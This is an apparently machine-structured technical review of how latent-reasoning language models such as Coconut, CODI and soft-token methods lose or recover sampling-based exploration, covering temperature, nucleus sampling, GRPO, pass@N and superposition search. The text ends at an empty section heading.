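# Exploration in Continuous Latent Reasoning Without a Next-Token Distribution

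## Reasoning in tokens and reasoning in vectors

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. On problems that take several steps, the model tends to answer more accurately if it first writes the steps out, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Latent reasoning is a variant in which some or all of the steps are vectors, long lists of numbers that the model computes and takes back as input without turning them into words. It can be much shorter than written reasoning because one vector may replace several tokens.

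The two also differ in how much variety they produce. A model that writes its steps can draw each token at random from the next-token distribution, a table of probabilities, so the same question can lead to many different attempts. A model that feeds vectors back has no such table for its reasoning steps, so it produces the same chain every time unless somebody adds randomness. Exploration means producing several different trajectories (whole sequences of reasoning steps) for one question, in the hope that at least one reaches the right answer. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several ways to restore exploration to models that reason in vectors.

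### One step of text generation

The computation behind a single token has a few fixed stages, which Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, write out in compact notation. The model looks up an embedding for every token of the text so far, a vector of fixed width that forms one row of a matrix $E$. A stack of transformer layers then processes the whole sequence, with each position drawing on the positions before it, and puts out one vector per position. The vector that leaves the top layer at the latest position is the last hidden state, $h_t$. Multiplying it by a decoding matrix $W$ gives one score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

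$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how widely the probabilities spread. As $\tau$ approaches 0, nearly all the probability moves to the highest-scoring token, and always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. Otherwise, the model samples a token at random from the distribution. In both cases, the chosen token's embedding becomes the input at the next position.

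A sampled token carries much less information than the hidden state that produced it. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3.5-billion-parameter model with hidden states of 5,280 numbers and a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. At each step, the model converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then keeps only one token. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, notes that if the hidden state encoded uncertainty between two continuations, that uncertainty is lost in decoding. The loss is not quite total, since later positions can still attend to what the lower layers computed at earlier ones.

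### Coconut and CODI

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, cut the path right after the last hidden state. Their method, Coconut (short for Chain of Continuous Thought), places a special marker after the question to open a latent mode. From there on the last hidden state goes straight in as the next input, where a token's embedding would otherwise stand. The decoding matrix, the softmax, the draw and the lookup all fall away. In the notation of You, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models*, with $x$ for the question and $f_\theta$ for the transformer with its trained weights $\theta$,

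$$h_{t+1} = f_\theta(h_{1:t}, x)$$

Each $h_t$ in this chain is a continuous thought. After a fixed number of thoughts, six in the arithmetic experiments, a second marker ends latent mode and the model generates its answer as ordinary text. Hao and colleagues also trained a classifier to decide when to stop, but it worked about as well as a fixed length, so they kept the fixed length for simplicity. They state that the next-token distribution "is not defined" in latent mode. One can still inspect a thought by multiplying it by $W$ and applying a softmax, but the result does not affect the next step.

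Nothing in the recurrence is random, so the question alone determines all six vectors. The model can sample only when it writes its answer. Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* that every sampled answer still comes from the same reasoning.

A pretrained model cannot simply start working this way. Its weights have learned to process token embeddings, and a raw hidden state belongs to a different region of the vector space, a mismatch that *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) sets out to repair. Nor does anyone know in advance what the right vectors would be, so there is no target to train them against. Coconut gets around this with a curriculum. The model first trains on ordinary written solutions. At stage $k$ the first $k$ written steps disappear and $k \times c$ continuous thoughts take their place, with $c = 2$ for arithmetic,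 and a last stage removes whatever text remains before the answer. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) writes the loss at stage $k$ as

$$\mathcal{L}^{(k)} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta\left(S^{(k+1 \ldots M)} \mid h_k, x\right)\right]$$

where $S^{(k+1 \ldots M)}$ stands for the written steps that are left out of $M$ in total. That paper describes the process as compressing the deleted steps into $h_k$. Hao and colleagues put it more cautiously: the loss rewards a thought only for helping to predict what comes later, so it need not preserve the deleted text at all.

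GPT-2, a small model from 2019, answered 34.1% of problems correctly on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems, when trained with Coconut. The same model scored 16.5% when trained to answer directly and 42.9% when trained to write out its steps. Without the curriculum, Coconut's accuracy fell to 14.4%. With the curriculum but with blank "pause" tokens in place of the vectors, accuracy was 24.1%, which suggests that the vectors contribute something beyond extra computing time.

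Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, attribute the remaining gap to the curriculum, arguing that whatever the model forgets at one stage damages all the later ones. They instead use self-distillation, with a single model as both teacher and student. As teacher, the model receives the question with the written steps and learns to predict the steps and answer. As student, it receives only the question, generates six continuous thoughts and learns to predict the answer. A third loss pulls the student's hidden activations towards the teacher's at every layer, but only at the colon in "The answer is:", where the effect of all the preceding reasoning should be visible. The training data omit the final written step because the teacher could otherwise copy the result from it, and its activations would then carry little reasoning. On GSM8K, CODI reached 43.7% accuracy with GPT-2, against 44.1%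 for written steps. With the larger Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 55.6% and 61.6%, a wider gap than with GPT-2.

CODI also passes each hidden state through a small trained network before feeding it back. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes both designs by writing the next input as $g(h_t)$, where $g$ either leaves the vector unchanged or is a learned map. Both versions of $g$ are deterministic. Accordingly, in *CODI*, Shen and colleagues reported a single run for each latent model but averaged ten sampled runs for the model that writes its steps.

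### Soft tokens

There is a way to feed back a continuous vector and still go through the vocabulary. A soft token is a weighted average of token embeddings, with the weights taken from the next-token distribution:

$$\tilde{e} = \sum_i p_i \, e_i$$

If the model gives "add" a probability of 0.7 and "multiply" 0.3, the next input is 0.7 times the first embedding plus 0.3 times the second. *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method as a drop-in replacement for written reasoning that requires no training. The model produces soft tokens until the most probable token is the one that ends the reasoning, then writes its answer normally. Zhang and colleagues call soft tokens "concept tokens", while *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) uses "soft token" only for the list of probabilities and calls the averaged embedding a "soft input".

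Zhang and colleagues chose soft tokens because raw hidden states make poor inputs in larger models. They write that models below about 7 billion parameters usually share one matrix between the input embeddings and the output layer, which keeps hidden states and embeddings roughly compatible. Larger models usually have two separate matrices, and a raw hidden state then works poorly as an input even after extensive retraining. A soft token always lies among the embeddings the model was trained with, but it is still an unusual input. Long runs of soft tokens can collapse into repetition, so Zhang and colleagues add a rule that ends the reasoning once the distribution has stayed sharply peaked for several steps.

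A soft token is computed from a table of probabilities over the vocabulary, whereas Coconut passes along a pure hidden state and skips the vocabulary altogether. The basic soft-token method averages over the table instead of sampling from it, so the chain is a deterministic function of the prompt, as Butt and colleagues stress. But the table and its temperature are available at every step, which gives exploration methods an obvious place to reintroduce randomness. Proponents of both designs argue that one vector can carry several lines of reasoning at once, which would reduce the need for sampling.

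### Models that repeat their layers

Papers on latent reasoning often include looped, or recurrent-depth, models, which keep the next-token distribution intact. These models apply the same layers several times before emitting a token. In the design of Geiping and colleagues, a few opening layers encode the text, a core block of four layers runs repeatedly, and a few closing layers turn the result into next-token probabilities. With 32 repetitions, the eight distinct layers amount to a network 132 layers deep. The loop starts from a random vector, but the model is designed to converge to the same state from any starting point, so the random start is not meant to produce variety.

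*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Ouro, a family of looped models that compute a softmax over the vocabulary after every pass. According to *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026), the 1.4-billion-parameter version repeats a stack of 24 layers and the 2.6-billion-parameter version repeats a stack of 48. After each pass, a small gate estimates the probability of stopping, and the model exits once the accumulated probability crosses a threshold. All the passes happen within one position, and the model then samples a token, so every method that relies on the next-token distribution works as before. Coconut and CODI instead loop from one position to the next and remove the token that would have come between the positions.

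### Sampling many attempts and using them

The usual measure of exploration is coverage, or pass@N: the share of questions for which at least one of $N$ sampled trajectories gives the right answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used the same quantity under the name test@N, decoding at temperature 0 for a single guess and at 0.7 for a hundred. To reduce the noise in the estimate, evaluators often draw a larger number $n$ of samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random subset of $k$ contains a correct one:

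$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 4 correct answers among 16 samples, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 about 73%.

Coverage assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer, but in practice a system has to choose one, a step called selection. Majority voting selects the answer that the most trajectories agree on. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed it as a replacement for greedy decoding and reported gains on all four language models tested. Best-of-N scores each trajectory and keeps the highest. Cobbe and colleagues trained a separate model, a verifier, to judge solutions, and reported that picking the best of 100 helped about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. Coverage can be much higher than accuracy after selection. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), going from 100 to 10,000 samples on the competition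 problems of the MATH benchmark raised a Llama model's coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the biggest accuracy gain from voting or reward models was from 40.50% to 41.41%. An increase in pass@N therefore shows that the samples contain right answers to more problems, but doesn't show that a user would receive those answers.

Samples also drive reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The distribution from which it draws its steps is its policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of solutions to one question, 64 in that work, and gives each a reward $r_i$. The advantage of a solution is its reward relative to the group:

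$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If one attempt in four is right and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, its advantage is about +1.7 and theirs about −0.6. The update multiplies each advantage by a policy ratio, which is the probability of the sampled token under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that drew it. This makes the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely. A clipping rule limits the effect of large changes in the ratio. Training with GRPO raised the score of DeepSeekMath's 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K from 82.9% to 88.2%. GRPO needs attempts that differ, since none in an identical group is better or worse than the rest, and it needs a probability for every step.

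### The usual test bed

Most experiments on latent reasoning use GSM8K. Cobbe and colleagues had people write its roughly 8,500 problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. About 7,500 of the problems are for training, which is too few to teach a model a new way of reasoning. For *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) therefore had GPT-4 write some 400,000 more, which they cleaned into a training set of about 378,000 called GSM8K-Aug. They kept the original test problems unchanged. Later papers give the size of the training set as 385,000. Coconut's successors generally train on a version whose solutions contain only equations, with no words.

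Latent reasoning models are mostly small. Coconut and CODI began on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and the latent models that You and colleagues tested have up to 4 billion. *SIM-CoT* (2025) goes further, using Llama models with up to 8 billion. Training is one obstacle to larger models, because a chain of $n$ thoughts takes $n+1$ passes through the network, which must run one after another.

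The written reasoning in these comparisons is accordingly short. The GPT-2 baseline of Hao and colleagues used 25 tokens per problem on average, while QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model that Zhang and colleagues tested, used about 1,550 on its correct solutions and got 96.7% of GSM8K right. The hidden-state models mostly score between a third and a little over a half on the same test. That leaves many unsolved questions on which a second, different attempt might succeed, so coverage is easier to improve than it would be for a model that already solves nearly everything.

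## What the next-token distribution provides and what is lost without it

A language model must compute the next-token distribution to write anything, so reusing it takes almost no extra computation. Researchers can use it for exploration in five ways: to sample different trajectories, adjust how widely they spread, restrict sampling to plausible steps, score the finished trajectories, and train on them. A model that reasons by feeding its hidden state back as input loses all five for its reasoning steps and keeps them only for the answer.

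### Drawing trajectories and adjusting their spread

Write $x$ for the question and $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ for the tokens of the reasoning. The model draws each token from a distribution that depends on everything before it, so the probability of a whole trajectory is a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

*GTS* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) describes exploration as taking $N$ independent draws from $\pi$ and then choosing or combining the answers. Each drawn token becomes part of the model's input, so one different word early on can lead to a different solution method. The draws also vary in length, because the token that ends the reasoning is an ordinary vocabulary entry and some draws reach it sooner than others. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu et al., 2026) counts this variable length among the advantages of written reasoning in training.

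Dividing the logits by the temperature $\tau$ is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling so that the total is 1 again:

$$p_i^{(\tau)} = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose a model partway through a word problem gives "subtract" a probability of 0.5, "add" 0.3, "divide" 0.15 and "yesterday" 0.05. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, giving about 0.685, 0.247, 0.062 and 0.007. A temperature of 2 takes square roots instead, giving about 0.379, 0.294, 0.208 and 0.120. In a hundred attempts, the model would choose "subtract" about 68 times at the lower temperature and about 38 times at the higher one.

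### Keeping the draws plausible

Lowering the temperature makes bad tokens less likely but never rules them out, and the risk adds up over a long text. If each step has a 5% chance of producing a nonsensical word, a 25-token solution has only a 28% chance of containing none.

Top-k sampling deals with this by keeping the $k$ most probable tokens and rescaling. In the example, $k = 2$ leaves "subtract" at 0.625 and "add" at 0.375. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, fixes a share of the probability instead of a number of tokens. It keeps the smallest set $V$ of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold $q$, and divides by their total:

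$$\sum_{i \in V} p_i \ge q, \qquad p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in V} p_j} \ \text{ for } i \in V, \qquad p'_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

With $q = 0.9$, the two most likely tokens have a combined probability of only 0.8, so the set must also include "divide". The new probabilities are 0.526, 0.316, 0.158 and 0.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling because no single $k$ suits every position in a text. A small $k$ excludes most of the good options when dozens of words would do equally well, while a large $k$ admits poor candidates when only one or two words make sense, and rescaling then raises the probability of those poor candidates. The nucleus changes size with the distribution, typically holding between one and a thousand tokens.

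Users often combine all three controls. *LaTER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the officially recommended settings for the open model Qwen3-14B, which are temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20. Combining the controls limits the choice of words more than using any one of them alone. In the four-word example, applying temperature 0.5 and then a nucleus of 0.9 leaves only "subtract" and "add", with probabilities 0.735 and 0.265.

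### Why the likeliest text is poor text

Random sampling would be unnecessary if the most probable text were also the best. Holtzman and colleagues tested whether it is by having a 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continue the openings of web documents. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. They then measured perplexity, which is low when the model assigns the text high probability, and counted the passages that ended by repeating a phrase at least three times.

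| Method | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Beam search, which looks for the most probable text overall, got stuck repeating phrases such as the name of a Mexican university. The model gives human writing a much lower probability per token than beam search's output, so Holtzman and colleagues reject the explanation that the search was too weak to find better text with an even higher probability. They also found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs, so repetition reinforces itself.

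They conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious. They cite the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, under which a speaker who wants to be informative keeps using words the listener could not have predicted. Text in which every word is as predictable as possible therefore doesn't resemble human writing. Sampling from the full distribution fails in the opposite way. Tens of thousands of unlikely tokens each have a tiny probability, but their combined probability is high enough that sampling regularly draws one, and one bad draw makes the rest of the text harder to continue sensibly.

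Others attribute the problem to training. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, argued that the standard objective gives too much probability to repeats and common words. They added a penalty for these during training, and human judges then preferred the model's beam-search output to nucleus sampling. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) traces much of the problem to repetitive passages in the training data. If either is right, a better-trained model's most likely text could be good, and the case for random sampling would depend less on the nature of language.

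The argument applies only partly to arithmetic. Holtzman and colleagues wrote about open-ended text and noted that repetition matters less where the input tightly constrains the output, as in translation. A word problem with one right answer is closer to that case, and greedy decoding does reasonably well on it. Still, several attempts are useful only if they differ and still make sense, and nucleus sampling can produce such attempts only because the distribution ranks every candidate token.

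### Scoring and training on trajectories

The probabilities that produced a trajectory also give it a score. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the answer tokens $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ add a second sum:

$$\log \pi(y, a \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \sum_{s} \log p(a_s \mid x, y, a_{<s})$$

A system can generate many solutions and rerank them by log-likelihood, usually divided by length so that longer texts are not at a disadvantage. It can also use this score during generation, as beam search does by extending several partial texts and keeping the best few at each step. Suppose the path that begins with "subtract" has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and the path that begins with "add" has 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. Their products are 0.10 and 0.243, or −2.30 and −1.41 as logarithms. Greedy decoding picks "subtract" and misses the more likely path, while a beam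 of two keeps both paths and can compare them. Holtzman and colleagues found that high likelihood does not guarantee quality, but the score requires no extra computation or second model.

Reinforcement learning uses the same quantities. In its simplest form, it multiplies the log-probability of each attempt by the attempt's advantage and adjusts the weights to increase the result. GRPO works with the policy ratio,

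$$\rho_t = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

and maximises $\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}, \ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)$, where $\hat{A}$ is the advantage. If "add" had a probability of 0.30 when the model drew it and has 0.36 after an update, the ratio is 1.2. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, raising it further brings no additional gain. Both probabilities come straight from the softmax.

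The distribution also shows how much exploration remains. Its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. For the four words it is 1.14 in natural units, against a maximum of 1.39, and at temperature 0.5 it falls to 0.81. Entropy that sinks towards zero during training is a warning that the attempts are becoming identical.

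### Sampling only the answer

A hidden-state model can sample only the tokens in its answer. In Hao and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, Coconut used 8.2 steps per problem, six of which were continuous thoughts, so the written answer was only about two tokens long. Written solutions, by contrast, had about 25 places where sampling could change the course of the reasoning.

More important than the number of draws is what they can change. In written reasoning, the overall probability of an answer $a$ is an average over all the ways of getting there. In the latent loop, it depends on a single chain of $K$ thoughts:

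$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, y) \qquad \text{against} \qquad p(a \mid x) = p(a \mid x, h_{1:K})$$

Suppose the thoughts contain a mistake and lead to 18 with probability 0.6 and to the right answer, 20, with probability 0.1. Ten answers sampled from these thoughts will include 20 about 65% of the time, so coverage goes up, but only because the model has made more guesses. Majority voting over such answers will nearly always return 18, the same answer as greedy decoding. Voting over different trajectories can overturn a greedy mistake, because several solutions that approach the problem differently may agree on 20. Wang and colleagues decode the answer greedily in their *GTS* experiments and randomize only the thoughts, so that lucky guesses don't inflate their results.

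*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) studies counting problems, such as finding how many true-or-false assignments satisfy a logical formula. Exact counting is generally intractable, but for some of these problems a randomised algorithm can estimate the count efficiently. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, its estimate is within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$ of the true count, and its running time is polynomial in the input size, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$. A model that samples its written steps can run such an algorithm, using its draws as the source of randomness, but a model with deterministic latent steps cannot.

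Letting the latent model sample its output does not close the gap. Imagine that the task is to produce a random solution, one symbol at a time, with every valid solution equally likely. The correct probability for the next symbol is then a ratio of two counts:

$$p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) = \frac{\text{number of solutions that begin with } y_{1:i}}{\text{number of solutions that begin with } y_{<i}}$$

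Before each draw, the latent loop has to work out this ratio deterministically, which brings back the original counting problem. In an experiment on colouring graphs, a model that sampled its written steps covered the valid colourings fairly evenly, while the latent model concentrated on a smaller subset. (For the latent side, Xu and Sato used a looped transformer, because they found Coconut harder to train.)

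The proof assumes that some counting problems have efficient randomised approximations but no efficient deterministic ones. Nobody has proved this, and many complexity theorists expect it to be false because they think efficient deterministic algorithms can always replace efficient randomised ones. The result also doesn't mean that latent reasoning is weaker in general, since Xu and Sato prove that it needs fewer steps on problems that split into parallel parts. In their experiments, four loops evaluated arithmetic expressions with 99.4% accuracy, against 82.5% for 64 written steps. Their comparison suggests, more narrowly, that randomness during the reasoning can help in ways that randomness in the answer alone cannot.

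### The other four uses in a latent loop

Latent reasoning loses the spread that temperature controls as well as the random draws. A user can still set a temperature, but it has no effect until the answer because no softmax feeds into the next latent step. Dividing the hidden state by the temperature $\tau$ would only make the next input vector longer or shorter, and that vector would still be the same on every run.

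A measure of plausibility is harder to replace. A vocabulary is finite, so a model can rank every token and discard the least likely ones. Hidden states form a continuous space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The model would never produce most points in this space, and the deterministic update does not show where the usable region ends. Anyone who adds randomness has to decide how far to move and in which directions, which a density over thoughts would specify.

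Scoring fails because the only possible trajectory has a probability of 1 by construction, which leaves only the sum over the answer tokens of the two sums in the log-likelihood. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* points out that adding noise does not solve this by itself, because it produces several trajectories but no likelihoods for ranking them. Best-of-N and beam search therefore don't carry over directly. Existing models that grade written reasoning step by step can't score these trajectories either, because they take text as input and continuous thoughts are not text. The paper therefore trains a separate scorer for hidden states.

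The policy ratio becomes useless for training, because any weight update slightly changes the hidden states and gives the exact chain that earned a reward zero probability under the new model. Every step of the loop is still differentiable, so in principle gradients from a reward for a sampled answer could adjust the thoughts that led to it. But such training would only compare different answers sampled from one line of reasoning, without trying others. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* identifies a second obstacle besides the missing likelihood. Most latent models use a fixed number of thoughts, so rewards cannot teach them to think longer about harder questions.

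Soft tokens are a partial exception, since temperature and nucleus sampling still have probabilities to adjust. In the example, temperature 0.5 changes the weights of "subtract" and "add" to 0.685 and 0.247, and a nucleus of 0.9 removes "yesterday". But these methods only change the weights in the mixture, and every run still gets the same mixture.

### What the output head can still show

Researchers can still decode a continuous thought with the probe $\text{softmax}(W h_t)$. When Hao and colleagues applied it to Coconut's first thought on a word problem, the top tokens often matched intermediate values in the calculation. The probe produces a probability distribution with an entropy, but this distribution is not the missing policy.

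A probe's output is a distribution over tokens, but the next step takes a vector as input. The probe may assign probability 0.5 to "subtract" and 0.3 to "add", and the next input is still $h_t$ with certainty. Sampling a token from the probe and feeding in that token's embedding would make that step ordinary written reasoning.

The training-free version of *LaTER* uses a probe to decide when a model should switch from reasoning in vectors to writing out its steps. The model switches when the probe's entropy exceeds 7 or its top token is one that would normally end a text. Li and colleagues found that early thoughts tend to decode to blanks and line breaks, and later ones often to end markers, even though none of these tokens goes back into the model. With the switch, Qwen3-14B solved 73.3% of the AIME 2025 problems, against 70.0% with written reasoning alone, and used about a third fewer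 tokens. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gain in accuracy is one problem.

Entropy is a poor measure of exploration here. It tended to rise during the latent phase of *LaTER*. Li and colleagues interpret this as a broader search, but the chain was deterministic, so it followed only one trajectory. The scale of the entropy also differed by more than a factor of ten between problems, so they concluded that one threshold for all questions is too coarse.

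The hybrid design also limits the effect of losing sampling. In a variant with a fixed number of latent steps, the best results came with 50 to 60 latent steps out of 10,000 to 12,000 total tokens, so nearly all the reasoning was still text that the model could sample as usual. The loss matters most for models like Coconut and CODI, which do all their reasoning in vectors.

### Lost sampling as an argument for text

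In online forums about AI, people who debate whether future models will reason in vectors often call such reasoning "neuralese". The usual argument for it is that writing a token loses information, since a token carries only about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 entries. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a survey of the debate, lists this loss first among its six arguments in favour. Its seven arguments against include the cost of training and the value of being able to read a model's reasoning, but not the loss of sampling.

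Some participants argue that losing token sampling is important because random draws are useful in themselves, especially since they favor sensible continuations. A model that passes vectors along instead of tokens becomes deterministic, so it cannot use best-of-N or search a tree of alternatives. If those techniques matter a great deal in training or in use, developers have a reason to stay with text.

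A related post, *the case against continuous chain of thought neuralese*, compares tokens to the relay stations of a digital telephone network. Each relay rounds the signal to the nearest valid symbol, which removes small errors, whereas errors build up along an analogue line. Choosing a token is also an identifiable decision that a model can return to and change, so it can search its reasoning as a tree and backtrack. A chain of vectors has no such branching points. The post includes no experiments and acknowledges that errors may not have time to accumulate in short chains. Coconut and CODI use only six latent thoughts, so they don't test whether errors accumulate over longer chains.

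Latent reasoning is compatible with sampling. Later work shows that random noise is enough to make latent models produce different attempts, and that coverage then rises with the number of samples. You and colleagues also used a trained scorer to run both best-of-N and beam search on hidden states. These results answer only the simplest part of the argument, the claim that latent models cannot produce different attempts.

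The helpful bias is harder to replace. Sampling from the next-token distribution favours continuations that training on a vast amount of text has made probable, whereas simple noise has no comparable bias towards promising directions. In *GTS*, token sampling improved the odds of a right answer more than random disturbances to Coconut's thoughts did. Methods that learn where to add noise, or that draw from the vocabulary inside a continuous chain, try to recover that bias. Noise also does not solve the problem raised by the relay argument, because it adds errors of its own, but discrete draws inside the chain could restore some of the rounding.

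A third possibility is to train a model with soft tokens and then let it reason in ordinary tokens when answering questions. Butt and colleagues obtained their best results this way. Continuous steps were useful during training, but ordinary sampling was still the better choice afterwards.

### Five tests for a replacement

Each of the five uses gives a test for methods that bring randomness back into latent reasoning, and a method can pass some and fail others. For example, leaving dropout switched on disables random parts of the network on each run. This produces different trajectories, and the dropout rate can be adjusted, but there is no simple formula for how likely a particular trajectory was.

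| Use of the distribution | What a replacement has to provide |
|---|---|
| Drawing trajectories | Repeated runs on one question reach different answers, including right ones that the deterministic run misses. |
| Adjusting the spread | One setting moves gradually from the deterministic chain to wide variety, preferably without a new search for the right value on every model and task. |
| Keeping draws plausible | Draws stay among vectors that the model can use, and vary more where several continuations make sense than where only one does. |
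| Scoring | The likelihood of a finished trajectory is computable and helps to separate good trajectories from bad ones. |
| Training | The same trajectory has a computable likelihood before and after an update, and some measure shows when exploration is dying out. |

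## Whether one continuous thought can hold several paths at once

If one vector could hold every promising line of reasoning at once, a latent model would have little need for sampling, because a single run would explore the same paths as many written attempts. Researchers call such a vector a superposition. Proofs and small experiments show that a model can reason this way, but the pretrained language models that researchers have examined mostly do not.

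### Coconut's thoughts as a breadth-first search

The idea goes back to Hao and colleagues, who tested Coconut on the ProsQA logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists rules about invented categories, such as "every dax is a wug", and asks which of two categories a named individual belongs to. The rules form a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way links, and the solver has to find a route of three to six links among many dead ends. GPT-2 solved 97.0% of the puzzles with Coconut, compared with 77.5% when it wrote out its steps and 76.7% when it answered directly.

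Hao and colleagues explained the gap by proposing that the model does a breadth-first search, which visits every node one link from the start, then every node two links away, and so on. A model that writes out its chain has to name one node at each step and may name the wrong one. As evidence, they let the model continue in words after some of its thoughts and compared the probabilities it gave to the possible next nodes. After the first thought, one node had most of the probability and two others had some. After the second, the leading node had still more. They interpreted this as a search that starts broad and then narrows.

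Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, point out that this analysis does not show which node had the highest probability. In their own Coconut models, it was the final answer. A model that had found the answer before its first thought would produce the same pattern of probabilities without searching.

### A construction for graph search

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proved that a transformer with only two layers can carry out such a search. The model is given a graph, a starting node and two candidate nodes, exactly one of which can be reached from the start. For example, the graph might have the links A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→F and X→Y, and the model would have to decide whether F or Y can be reached from A.

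The prompt writes each link as three tokens: the source node, the target node and a marker. In the first layer, attention copies the source and target onto the marker, so that one position holds the whole link. In the second layer, the current thought is compared with the source of every link. If the source is already in the thought, the link receives attention and its target joins the thought. A final stage discards anything with a very small weight, makes the remaining weights equal and rescales the vector to length 1. After $c$ steps the thought is

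$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

where $V_c$ is the set of nodes within $c$ links of the start and $u_v$ is the embedding of node $v$. In the example, the search goes as follows.

| Thought | Nodes it contains | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 1 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.577 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.447 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 0.408 |

To answer, the model measures how much of each candidate the last thought contains. F scores 0.408 and Y scores 0, so it answers F. The model never had to choose between B and C, although B leads to a dead end.

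The number of thoughts needed is the graph's diameter $D$, the largest number of links separating any two connected nodes. For written reasoning with a fixed number of layers, the best known method takes on the order of $n^2$ steps for $n$ nodes. A graph with 100 nodes and a diameter of 10 would therefore take ten thoughts, or roughly 10,000 written tokens. But nobody has proved that written reasoning needs so many, and Zhu and colleagues leave that question to future work. Written reasoning can also reach F in three steps if the first node chosen happens to be C, but continuous thought doesn't depend on that guess.

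The proof also requires all token embeddings to be at right angles to one another, so the vector must have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. Real language models have far fewer dimensions than that. Zhu and colleagues suggest that nearly perpendicular embeddings would be enough in practice. They trained a small model to see whether it would find the same solution. The model had two layers and 768 dimensions, started from random weights, and was trained on ProsQA puzzles with a separate token for every node. At stage $i$ of training, it learned to output the $i$-th node of the correct route after $i$ thoughts.

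This model solved nearly all the puzzles, while a model of the same size that wrote its steps solved about 75% and a 12-layer model that did so solved 83%. The first model's attention matched the construction. At the first step, it gave links from reachable nodes an average score of 2.12 and other links 0.04. By the fourth step, however, its search favored the correct route. Links on that route still scored 2.23, while the average for reachable links had dropped to 0.29. Training on the correct route might explain this preference, so Zhu and colleagues also trained a version to name a random node at the right distance. That version was just as accurate and developed similar preferences, which they could not explain.

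### How many paths fit into one vector

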